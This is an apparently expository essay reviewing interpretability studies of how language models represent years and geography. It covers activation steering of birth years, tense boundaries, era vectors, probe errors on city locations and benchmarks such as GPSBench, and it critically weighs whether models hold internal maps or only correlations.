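In March 2024, Heinzerling and Inui moved from single neurons to directions in the activations. They asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the last token of the name. For the activations X and the model's answers y, partial least squares first finds the direction

u = the vector of length one that maximises cov(Xu, y)

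After finding a direction, the method removes what that direction explains and searches again. Seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91. When the answers were shuffled, the method found no directions that predicted them.

To change an answer, they added αu to the activation, varying the strength α from the lowest to the highest value suggested by the fitting data. The table shows the birth year the model gave for Popper, who was born in 1902, after shifting the activation along three of the directions, with strength rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

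| Strength | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |

Direction 5 never moved the stated year the wrong way, and its rank correlation with that year was 0.98. But the year rose by 110 at one end and fell by only 22 at the other, with long stretches where it didn't change. With direction 1, the stated year jumped back to 1619 and then returned to the nineteenth century. Across 100 held-out people, the average correlation was 0.84 for year of birth and 0.90 for the year someone's career began. The stated year mostly moved in the expected direction, though not by a predictable amount.

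Pushing along the birth-year direction also moved the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. This is expected on a timeline, because someone born in 1960 can't have died in 1950, but a general push towards larger numbers would have the same effect.

Modell's goal was more specific. He tried to make Llama-2-7B complete a prompt about a song, film or book with a chosen year, by adding vectors at one layer that trace the curve for release dates his method had found in the model. He had partial success. This is a better test than a rank correlation because the intervention can fail by producing the wrong date.

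Heinzerling and Inui had also asked whether a model compares two people's birth years using their positions along such a direction. They and others studied this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), with questions such as whether one person died before another. Five directions predicted the model's yes-or-no answers almost perfectly for births and deaths, but less reliably for latitudes. This result comes from decoding alone, and the researchers took the activation from the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer. A nearly complete answer would be easy to decode there whether or not the model had compared two dates.

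### Which years count as past

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tense to avoid asking for a number. After "In 1960 there", a model usually predicts "was", and after "In 2040 there" it should predict "is" or "will". The year where the balance tips shows what the model treats as the present. Across 13 models without chat training, it was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

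They then looked for the part of the activation that controls the verb's tense in OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a single direction on swaps, much as the best method in *RAVEL* did for cities. If a prompt about 1960 receives the component from a prompt about 2040, the verb should change from past to future. They found a direction that did this at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. The same training found no such direction in a model with random weights, and swaps from phrases such as "In summary there" did not work.

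Swaps from four-digit numbers that weren't dates worked more than 90% of the time in the early layers. The direction in those layers evidently responds to numbers that look like years, whatever they refer to. The test also has only two outcomes, so a feature that separates "before about 2023" from "after" would pass it even if it didn't place 1850 before 1950.

Simple counts can produce the same boundary. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of OLMo2's training text. In text from the second stage of training, the boundary was 2023 when they counted years and verbs in the same sentence, and 2024 when they counted only the exact phrase. The boundary was 2023 in the 1B model and 2024 in the 7B model.

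The year a model states and the year its grammar implies seem to depend on different mechanisms. When a prompt stated a new year, models repeated it in 94.6% of cases, but the boundary between tenses moved to match in only 1.7%. Editing a model's weights to move the boundary left the stated year almost unchanged.

### Writing from another century

In *Time Travel Engine* (January 2026), An, Liu and colleagues tried to move a model's writing between whole eras. They used Qwen2.5-14B, with and without chat training, and the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The English eras were Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern. They also defined four eras for Chinese.

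The models answered the same 15 tasks while playing a person from each era. The average activation for an era minus the average for the modern one gave a vector v. In the main version of the method, the researchers mixed this with the average from real historical texts, and ran a smooth curve through the eras so that they could also choose points in between. They added the vector to an activation h in proportion to its length:

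h ← h + λ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

with λ between 0.05 and 0.15, a push of 5% to 15%. Asked how to live a good life, Qwen with the Early Modern vector began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The vectors also made held-out historical texts easier for the model to predict, mostly when the era matched. This is clear control of output, but so far only of style.

An and colleagues also checked whether steered answers mentioned things from after the target era, such as a flashlight in an answer about lighting. To separate knowledge from style, they collected sentences with the same meaning in the English or Chinese of each era, found the main directions in which their activations differed, and removed those directions from v. The table shows the share of things mentioned that came from after the target era and the share that dated from it or earlier.

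| Model | Later things, full vector | Later things, style removed | Fitting things, full vector | Fitting things, style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Removing style made little difference except in Gemma, where anachronisms increased. That is some evidence that the vectors affect what a model mentions as well as its spelling. But the standard deviations are around 0.2 to 0.3, far larger than most of these differences. The two shares also don't add up to one, as they should, perhaps because some answers contained nothing that the researchers could date. A model that names fewer things will have fewer anachronisms, however accurately it represents dates.

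Mixing languages gives the clearest sign of what the vectors contain. When An and colleagues applied the Old English vector to a Chinese prompt, the model answered in Old English. With the Old Chinese vector, it answered an English prompt in Classical Chinese. They took this as evidence of a robust representation that unites time and language. A simpler reading is that each vector mostly controls which language the model writes in. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate "when" from "how", and for the oldest era, removing style noticeably increased anachronisms.

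### Features for single years

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) uses a much finer time scale, with facts that change from year to year between 2020 and 2024. A transcoder is a wide replacement for one of a model's small networks, trained to give the same output while using only a few of its features at a time. Its features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

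In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, mostly general ones such as "four-digit numbers representing years". They also found about 40 features for each year. Some of these responded to events of the time instead of the number itself, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. When the researchers tested people, places and events from 2015 to 2024, some features in the higher layers were active only for those from a particular period.

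They then suppressed the 31 general features while the model answered questions such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" The scores measure how well the answers match the correct ones for that year, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Year in the question | No edit | 31 time features | 31 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 2021 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
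| 2022 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The model also began to favour the answer it would give to "Who recently won?" over the answer for the stated year. This didn't happen with the random features, so Gemma needs these features to use the year in a question.

The comparison with random features is less even than it looks. Govindan and colleagues call their edit an ablation, but it replaced each feature's value n with −2(1 + n). A feature at 3 goes to −8, while one that was off goes only to −2. Random features are mostly off, so the edit changed them less. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing the random features did nearly as much damage as suppressing the time features, and suppressing the time features also lowered scores on school mathematics problems.

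Pushing the model towards a chosen year worked much less well than removing the year. When the researchers amplified the features for 2022 in questions about who had "recently" won, the score for the 2022 answer rose from 0.02 to 0.15, compared with 0.42 when the question included 2022. For 2024, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. They suggest that the word "recently" still counteracted the change, and that amplifying the features across almost the whole prompt blurred the signal. The result shows control of the model's output, but is weak evidence that the model stores a year that can be reset.

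### Logarithmic years and date arithmetic

Two other studies compared activations with behaviour without changing either. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, for every pair from 1525 to 2524. In most models, the ratings best fitted a scale that measures each year's distance from a reference year R on a logarithmic scale. For years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

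d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With R fixed at 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log(20/10), or 0.69. This is about 14 times the distance between 1815 and 1825, which is log(210/200), or 0.05. When the prompt used the word "number" in place of "year", most models followed an ordinary logarithmic scale starting from zero.

They next looked for neurons that were more active for "Year: 1-8-7-4" than for "Number: 1-8-7-4". Typically 0.7% to 1.7% of neurons met their criteria. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 strongest neurons was lowest near the present and rose with distance into the past or future. The best fit to log|2025 − year| was in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, with an R² of 0.76 for past years.

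Activations and behaviour follow similar curves, but this is a correlation, as the researchers didn't change the neurons to see whether the ratings changed. They also picked the best layer in each model. The reference year is uncertain too, since a separate estimate from the ratings gave 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. Activity that rises on both sides of 2025 mostly measures distance from the present, so it can't by itself distinguish 1925 from 2125.

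The training text is a likely source of the pattern, as it was for the logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2. Li and colleagues found that text-embedding models also crowd distant years together.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models that arrange dates in an orderly way internally give better answers. They wrote 15,000 questions in five languages about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. For each model, they measured how badly the tokeniser breaks up dates and how well a linear probe recovers days, months and years from the activations. The table shows how these measures correlated with accuracy across models.

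| Language | Broken-up dates and date arithmetic | Probe R² and overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | Weak | 0.75 |
| German | Weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers gave the same split. Broken-up dates were the stronger predictor of errors in Arabic and Hausa, and the probe's score was the stronger predictor of accuracy in the other three languages. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are correlational. A model with more or better training could easily have both tidier activations and better arithmetic, even if the tidiness didn't help the arithmetic. Researchers could test this by disturbing the order of the years inside one model and checking whether its date arithmetic gets worse.

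### A date or only a period?

Changing a date in a model's representation should have consequences that changing a number or a style does not. Suppose an edit to the activation for Karl Popper's name makes the model place his birth 20 years later.

| Question about Popper | No edit | Birth moved 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1902 | 1922 |
| Age at the end of 1950 | 48 | 28 |
| Born before the First World War? | Yes | No |
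| Older than Hannah Arendt, born in 1906? | Yes | No |
| City of birth | Vienna | Vienna |

The question about Popper's age is the most useful, because a later birth year would make him younger, whereas a push towards larger numbers would raise both his birth year and his age. The comparison with Arendt helps to rule out a feature that represents a period rather than a year. A shift of only five years should reverse which of them is older, even though the vocabulary of 1902 and 1907 is nearly the same. As with Lyon, an obscure or invented example would be better.

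Era steering needs a similar test within one style of language. The Early Modern vector covers two centuries, and the telescope dates from 1608. If the model has a position on a timeline, steering it to 1550 and to 1650 should produce different answers about whether telescopes exist, even when the prompt asks for plain modern English. If steering only selects a style, it may change the spelling, but the answers should not depend on the date.

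No experiment on time included this combination of questions, but the evidence that models use what a probe finds is still somewhat stronger for time than for place. Pushes in Llama-2-13B moved stated birth years much more reliably than stated longitudes, and edits aimed at a particular year partly succeeded. The closest equivalent for place was the attempt to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires, but a country classifier still favoured Japan afterwards.

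Some of this advantage probably arises because a year is a short string of digits, so an edit can change it by favouring a digit or a larger number. That shortcut doesn't help to name the nearest city or the right country. Time also has only one dimension, which makes a suitable direction easier to find. There is no evidence yet, for either place or time, that an edit of a known size changes several related answers by the right amounts.

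## Internal map or correlation

Gurnee and Tegmark softened their claims between versions of their paper. In the original abstract, as Marcus quoted it in October 2023, they wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the later abstract, they wrote only that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", and that the question needs further investigation. The later paper also states that positions and dates aren't themselves a causal world model. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a fuller model is built on them, but say they haven't shown it.

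The later claim is much easier to defend, since a printed gazetteer also contains ingredients of a world model. The remaining dispute is whether Llama-2 arranges places as a map and uses that map, or whether the probe only picks up correlations between a place's location and what people write about it.

### The two arguments

Gurnee and Tegmark's case has four premises:

1. A linear probe can estimate the locations or dates of names left out of the fitting.
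2. The arrangement comes from the model and not from the probe, because the probe also works on new types of entry and, roughly, on countries and centuries left out of the fitting.
3. The model uses this arrangement, because individual neurons follow it without any training on coordinates.
4. An arrangement of places or dates that a model uses is an ingredient of a world model.

Nobody disputes the probe's accuracy, and the last premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends on the other two premises. The evidence for both is weak, because features for countries and larger regions could explain the results for the left-out countries and the neurons about as well as coordinates could.

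Marcus's reply can be set out the same way:

1. Older and simpler techniques had already recovered rough locations from text, in studies from 2009 and 2017.
2. Something that only correlates with location doesn't represent location.
3. A real map wouldn't have dozens of cities in the Atlantic, as the probe's does.
4. A model of the world has to support reliable answers to new questions, and there is no sign that this one does.

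The point about older techniques is correct, and Barenholtz later strengthened it by running the same probe on static vectors. But it concerns the source of the information, not how the language model uses it. Suppose someone works out the layout of an unfamiliar city from bus timetables. Travel times only correlate with distance, but if this person uses the layout to find a shortcut that no bus takes, they have a map. A language model could likewise build a map from word associations, so showing that the information began as correlations doesn't rule out an internal map.

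Better decoding can't settle whether a model has an internal map or only correlations, since a probe can succeed on country labels alone or miss information the model has. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that a high probe score can also come from the network's architecture rather than anything the model learned in training.

### Whose errors are in the Atlantic?

The misplaced cities count against the model only if the errors are the model's own. Ambiguous names can create such errors in a probe, but so can a pull towards the average that affects every regression that isn't perfect. For least squares with a baseline, the predictions ŷ and the true values y in the fitting data satisfy

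cov(ŷ, y) = var(ŷ) = R² var(y)

so a straight line fitted to the predictions against the true values has a slope of R², not 1. On average, the probe therefore pulls places towards the middle of the list. Suppose the average longitude were zero and R² were 0.91, about the score of the largest Llama-2 model. Places as far west as Boston, at 71 degrees west, would typically come out at about 65 degrees west. At Boston's latitude, that is roughly 500 km out to sea.

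This pull can't explain the cities that Marcus saw thousands of miles from the coast, but ambiguous names could.

Ernest Davis's challenge is a better test than the map itself because it checks whether the map affects the model's answers. The test is to ask the model how far a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the positions that the probe found, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. Davis bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't be, and said such a result would be evidence that the model doesn't use the map.

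To illustrate what the possible answers would mean, suppose a probe can't distinguish Newark in New Jersey from Newark-on-Trent in England, and places the name halfway between them, at 47 degrees north and 37.5 degrees west. The distances below are in kilometres.

| Position used for Newark | To Chicago | To Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1,130 | 5,430 |
| England | 6,230 | 1,720 |
| The probe's point in the Atlantic | 3,950 | 2,470 |

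If the model gave Newark's distance as 3,950 km from Chicago and 2,470 km from Lisbon, Davis would lose the bet, because it is hard to see where both numbers could come from except the position in the Atlantic. But correct distances wouldn't show that the model lacks a map. It may have memorised them, or the word "Chicago" may have made clear which Newark was meant, in which case the activation for "Newark" could have changed too. To allow for this, the researcher should apply the probe to the activation for "Newark" within the question, not to the name alone.

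Averaging repeated answers would also be a mistake. If a model answered 1,130 km half the time and 6,230 km the other half, the average would be 3,680 km. That is close to the distance to a point in the Atlantic, even though none of the answers placed Newark there.

A fairer version would use many towns with smaller errors and estimate β in

stated distance − true distance = β × (distance from the probe's position − true distance) + other errors

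If the model relies on the positions that the probe recovers, β should be close to 1. A clearly positive β would be evidence that it does, but a β close to zero would be ambiguous, because either the model doesn't use the positions or most of the errors come from the probe.

No published study seems to have run this test on real places. The closest result comes from *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), which covers structures such as spatial layouts and family trees. When the probe made larger errors about the type of relation between two things, Llama-3-8B also tended to do worse on questions about the structure. Errors about whether a relation existed showed no such correlation. So some of the probe's errors probably reflect errors in the model, but others may not. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a confusing description could make both the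 probe and the model fail.

### What a map needs besides resemblance

The probe found what philosophers call a structural correspondence, a pairing of states inside a system with things outside it in which relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, the activations for three cities might lie along some direction in the same order as the cities lie from south to north.

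Williams argues that such correspondences are far too common to count as representations. Seven books on a shelf can be paired with seven cities, the leftmost book with the northernmost city and so on, so that the order of the books matches the order of the cities from north to south. The shelf still isn't a map, but it would become one if someone used the order of the books to work out which way to travel.

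The usual requirement in this literature is therefore exploitation, which means the system must use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell is most active at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these associations between cells to find a short path to a goal, so a rat whose associations matched the maze poorly would choose worse routes.

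Williams divides exploitation into two questions. One is whether later processing responds to the internal relations. If neurons differed in colour, someone could pair their shades with objects in the room, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which adding the same vector to the activations for different countries pushed the model towards naming their capitals. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the experiment suggests that some models respond to the offset between two activations.

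The other question is which correspondence explains the model's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies, even if its brain responds to those patterns. Language models have a much more plausible rival explanation, which is that the activations for cities may match the way people write about cities, which in turn matches the Earth. The match with the writing would then explain why the model answers correctly, and the match with the Earth would be a side effect.

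According to Williams, what counts as success for a model depends on how it was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because that is what people would still write. The same answer would be a failure for a model also trained on human ratings of whether its answers are true. Gurnee and Tegmark used Llama-2 models trained only to predict text, so by this standard an internal map in those models would have to help them predict text. It could, since a good way to predict sentences about flights and borders is to work out where the cities are.

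Williams also proposes adjusting the arrangement of activations in one layer to match either the real world or word statistics more closely, then comparing which change improves the model's predictions more. The test works only where word statistics don't match the real world. For instance, Nigeria may well appear more often with Lagos than with Abuja, its capital.

### One place and one date

For places, Williams considers *More than Correlation*, which found that pushing a city's activation away from its true coordinates made GPT-Neo much worse at naming the city's country. This is some evidence that GPT-Neo responds to the directions the probe found, but the pushes were so large that they may simply have damaged the activations.

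The study doesn't show that the match with real geography explains GPT-Neo's success. Williams notes that the study scored the answers against the facts, whereas GPT-Neo was trained only to predict text. The study also didn't change how well the activations match word associations and compare the effect with that of the pushes. Questions about countries are a poor way to make that comparison, because cities in the same country are usually close together both on the map and in text.

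Flight times would be a better test. New York and London appear together in many sentences but are about 5,600 km apart, so an arrangement based on word associations would put them much closer than a real map does. If moving them to their true distance apart improved GPT-Neo's predictions after "The flight from New York to London takes", and the same worked for less familiar pairs, that would be good evidence that the model uses real distances.

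For dates, the tense experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues is close to a real version of the Warsaw example. A model whose training data end in 2023 tends to treat 2025 as the future. That is wrong now, but it correctly predicts the text the model was trained on. Swapping the component for the year changed the verb's tense, so later processing also responds to that component.

The boundary between past and future follows the training data rather than the date on which someone uses the model, so in this case the match with text explains the model's success. The rest of the timeline could still depend on real time, because earlier years come in the same order in history and in what people write, with 1850 before 1950 in both. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the uneven spacing of years in GPT-2, which gives recent decades more room. If spacing the years evenly made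 a model better at working out how long ago something happened, its success would depend on the match with real time.

### Land or water

In August 2025, a blogger called henry tried to draw a model's world map without using a probe. For each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes, henry gave the model the coordinates and told it to reply only "Land" or "Water" (Willison, 2025, *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*).

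When a model's probabilities were available, henry divided the probability of "Land" by the combined probability of both answers. If "Land" had a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point scored 0.75. For most other models, henry asked the question four times and used the share of "Land" answers as the score. Plotting the scores produced a map. Most maps had one point every two degrees, which takes about 16,000 questions.

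| Model | Map |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Land everywhere |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | More land in the north-east, little in the south-west |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Smooth, separate masses for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Recognisable continents, with the West especially clear |
| GPT-4.1 | Among the sharpest |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Far cruder than GPT-4.1 |

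Willison singled out Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results. Larger models tended to draw better maps, but Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, drew a worse one than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and a Qwen model trained further for programming did much worse than the ordinary version. Comparing sharpness across companies is risky, because four answers per point allow only five shades, and henry could afford only one answer per point for Claude Opus.

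Memorised coordinates could explain a lot of this. Training text gives coordinates for many towns and landmarks, nearly all of them on land, so a model could answer "Land" whenever the numbers resembled a pair it had seen next to a town's name. The smooth outlines in the smaller models rule out a simple list of exact matches, which would produce specks of land around well-known places. But a model that blurred together thousands of remembered towns would also produce smooth outlines.

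Empty land would be a better test, because a model that relied on remembered towns should shrink the Sahara and the interior of Greenland and exaggerate small islands that people write about often. At least one map had a faint cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Nothing on Earth matches that cross, so the digits themselves must have affected the answers.

The picture also shows less about the model's internal arrangement than it seems to. The model answered each question separately, and henry's program put the answers side by side. A long table of coordinates labelled "land" or "water" would produce the same picture. The experiment also starts from coordinates, while the Llama-2 probe starts from names. A model could correctly label a point in the Atlantic as water even if that information had no connection to its activation for any city.

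Other tests look for memorised coordinates more directly. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the location of a landmark in Innsbruck. The typical errors were 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini. Gemini's answers varied by less than 20 m in each direction, but their latitude was consistently off by about 300 m. Such precise but wrong answers look like recalled coordinates, perhaps those of something nearby, rather than readings from a rough map.

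Models are less likely to have memorised records for ordinary towns. *GPSBench* gave 14 models the name of a city and one of its coordinates, and asked for the other. On average, their answers were within a tenth of a degree 8.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%. The published example asks for the longitude of a San Diego at 10.33 degrees north, which is not the one in California, so part of the difficulty was recognising the right town.

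*GPSBench* also added random errors of up to about a kilometre to coordinates before asking which city was there. Accuracy barely changed, and the paper concluded that models rely on general geographic knowledge rather than memorised strings of digits. But a kilometre is only about 0.009 degrees of latitude. Errors this small would prevent an exact match, but a model could still pick the town whose memorised coordinates were closest.

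### Distances, directions and borders

The behavioural evidence closest to Davis's question gives some support to an internal map. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) asked a language model for distances between cities, and the answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances. It then used the stated distances to estimate where cities were, with an average error of 347 km, compared with 190 km using the true distances and 1,440 km using random ones. Counts of how often cities appeared together did about as badly as random distances. The model's answers were therefore consistent enough to draw a fairly accurate map, at least for those cities.

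The results are worse for less familiar places. In *DistRAG*, Schneider and O'Sullivan (2025) found that language models are too unreliable to use alone for distances between cities and towns, and built a system that looks the distances up.

*GPSBench* has the broadest recent comparison. The table gives its scores, in per cent, for three kinds of question. Guessing would score 25% on the first two.

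| Model | Direction between two named cities | Nearest of four cities | Distance from given coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 80.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.8 | 84.4 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2 | 86.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.5 | 73.3 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.6 | 89.6 | 99.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.7 | 71.3 | 97.6 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 81.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 12.4 | 68.2 |

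The direction questions are the most relevant because they give only the names of two cities on the same continent. The scores are modest, but they probably understate what the models have learned. When given coordinates, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on exact compass bearings but only 70.7% on choosing between north, south, east and west. In one published example, the question is the direction from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal, and the only accepted answer is "west". The shortest route starts at a bearing of about 321 degrees, which is slightly closer to north than to west, so a model with accurate locations for both places could still be marked wrong.

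The nearest-city scores also need careful interpretation, because the sample question prints the coordinates beside each city's name. A model could calculate the answer from these without knowing where any of the cities are. Some small models scored far below 25% (Mistral Small scored 0.6%), which suggests that they failed to answer in the required form.

The tests used models from late 2025 or earlier, with extended reasoning off or low, so current models with full reasoning may do much better. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) found that models of up to 120 billion parameters could succeed at a wide range of geographic tasks, but smaller ones might close the gap only when they reasoned before answering.

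Accuracy on the *GPSBench* tasks that need knowledge of places was 75.8% for North America and 59.6% for East Asia. Accuracy on tasks that need only calculation varied much less by region. One would expect this pattern if a model's knowledge of a place depends on how much text covers it, whether or not the model arranges that knowledge as a map.

One of the errors comes close to what Davis had in mind. GPT-4.1 was asked which of Hunts Cross, Atkarsk, Moskovskiy, Challans and Rye was furthest from the others. The correct answer was Rye, because the intended town was the one in Australia. GPT-4.1 took it to be the town in England and chose Atkarsk in Russia, which would be right if Rye were in England. So a mistake about one town's location carried through to a comparison with the others, as it should in a model that uses locations. But GPT-4.1 wrote that Rye is in East Sussex before answering,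 so the location it used was already in its text and may not have come from anything like the arrangement that a probe finds.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested a finer scale by asking Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters about electoral wards in English cities. They asked about direction, whether two wards were more than about 48 km apart, and whether one bordered or lay within another. They also paired each yes-or-no question with its opposite, and counted a model as consistent only if it got both right. For example, if Prescot is west of Todmorden, the model should say yes to "west" and no to "east". A model that always says yes would get half of these questions right but would never count as consistent.

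The models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions but low consistency on the pairs. Linear probes could still recover most of these relations from the activations, and worked fairly well on a region left out of the fitting, except in the Mistral models. Supplying the measured distance and the threshold for "far" didn't improve the answers. The models are small and the places obscure, but the result shows that a relation can be easy to decode from a model's activations even when the model answers questions about it inconsistently.

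### How a model can be right without a map

A model could give the correct distance between Lyon and Nairobi in several ways. The distance may have appeared in its training text. The model may have learned only that Lyon is in France and Nairobi is in Kenya, and give a typical distance between the two countries. It may recall both pairs of coordinates as text and apply the standard formula. The best models in *GPSBench* did this calculation almost perfectly when the coordinates were in the question. Or the model may compare two positions on an internal map.

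Well-chosen questions can rule out some of these. The 18,196 places in *GPSBench* form about 166 million pairs, and no text lists all those distances, so a model can't have memorised all its good answers for random pairs. Typical distances between countries don't help when both places are in the same country. It is harder to rule out that a model recalls the coordinates of both places and calculates the distance, especially if it reasons before answering. Such a model does use latitude and longitude, but the arrangement of its activations for city names might play no part.

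Inventing the geography is a cleaner way to exclude memorised answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places, then asked it about pairs that hadn't appeared together. For example, if the training text puts B 3 km east of A and C 4 km north of B, the model should work out that C is 5 km from A, on a bearing of about 37 degrees.

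Even a correct answer here could come from either of two mechanisms. The model might have positioned all three places on a common map, or it might have stored two separate links and combined them when asked. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models on family trees, age comparisons and other relations stated in a prompt, and found mostly the second mechanism. The larger models could infer relations that the prompt didn't state, even between invented names.

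To see how the models did this, the researchers replaced activations from one prompt with activations from another. One prompt said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. Another described Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same way. When the researchers replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve", the model answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had represented the family's structure separately from the names. But further experiments indicated that it stored mainly the links between pairs of people, and computed longer relations only when a question required them.

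The models read these relations in the prompt rather than learning them in training, so this result isn't evidence about Lyon or Karl Popper. But it shows that a model can get an age comparison right without first placing the people on a timeline. In their study of spatial reasoning, An and colleagues similarly found that the features for relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped very little. One would expect more overlap if a single map served all three.

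A researcher could use the invented places to distinguish the two mechanisms. After the model has learned both facts, the researcher could edit only the link between B and C, so that C is 4 km south of B instead of north. If the model combines links when asked, it should now put C on a bearing of about 143 degrees from A, but if it has already stored a position for C relative to A, it should still answer 37 degrees.
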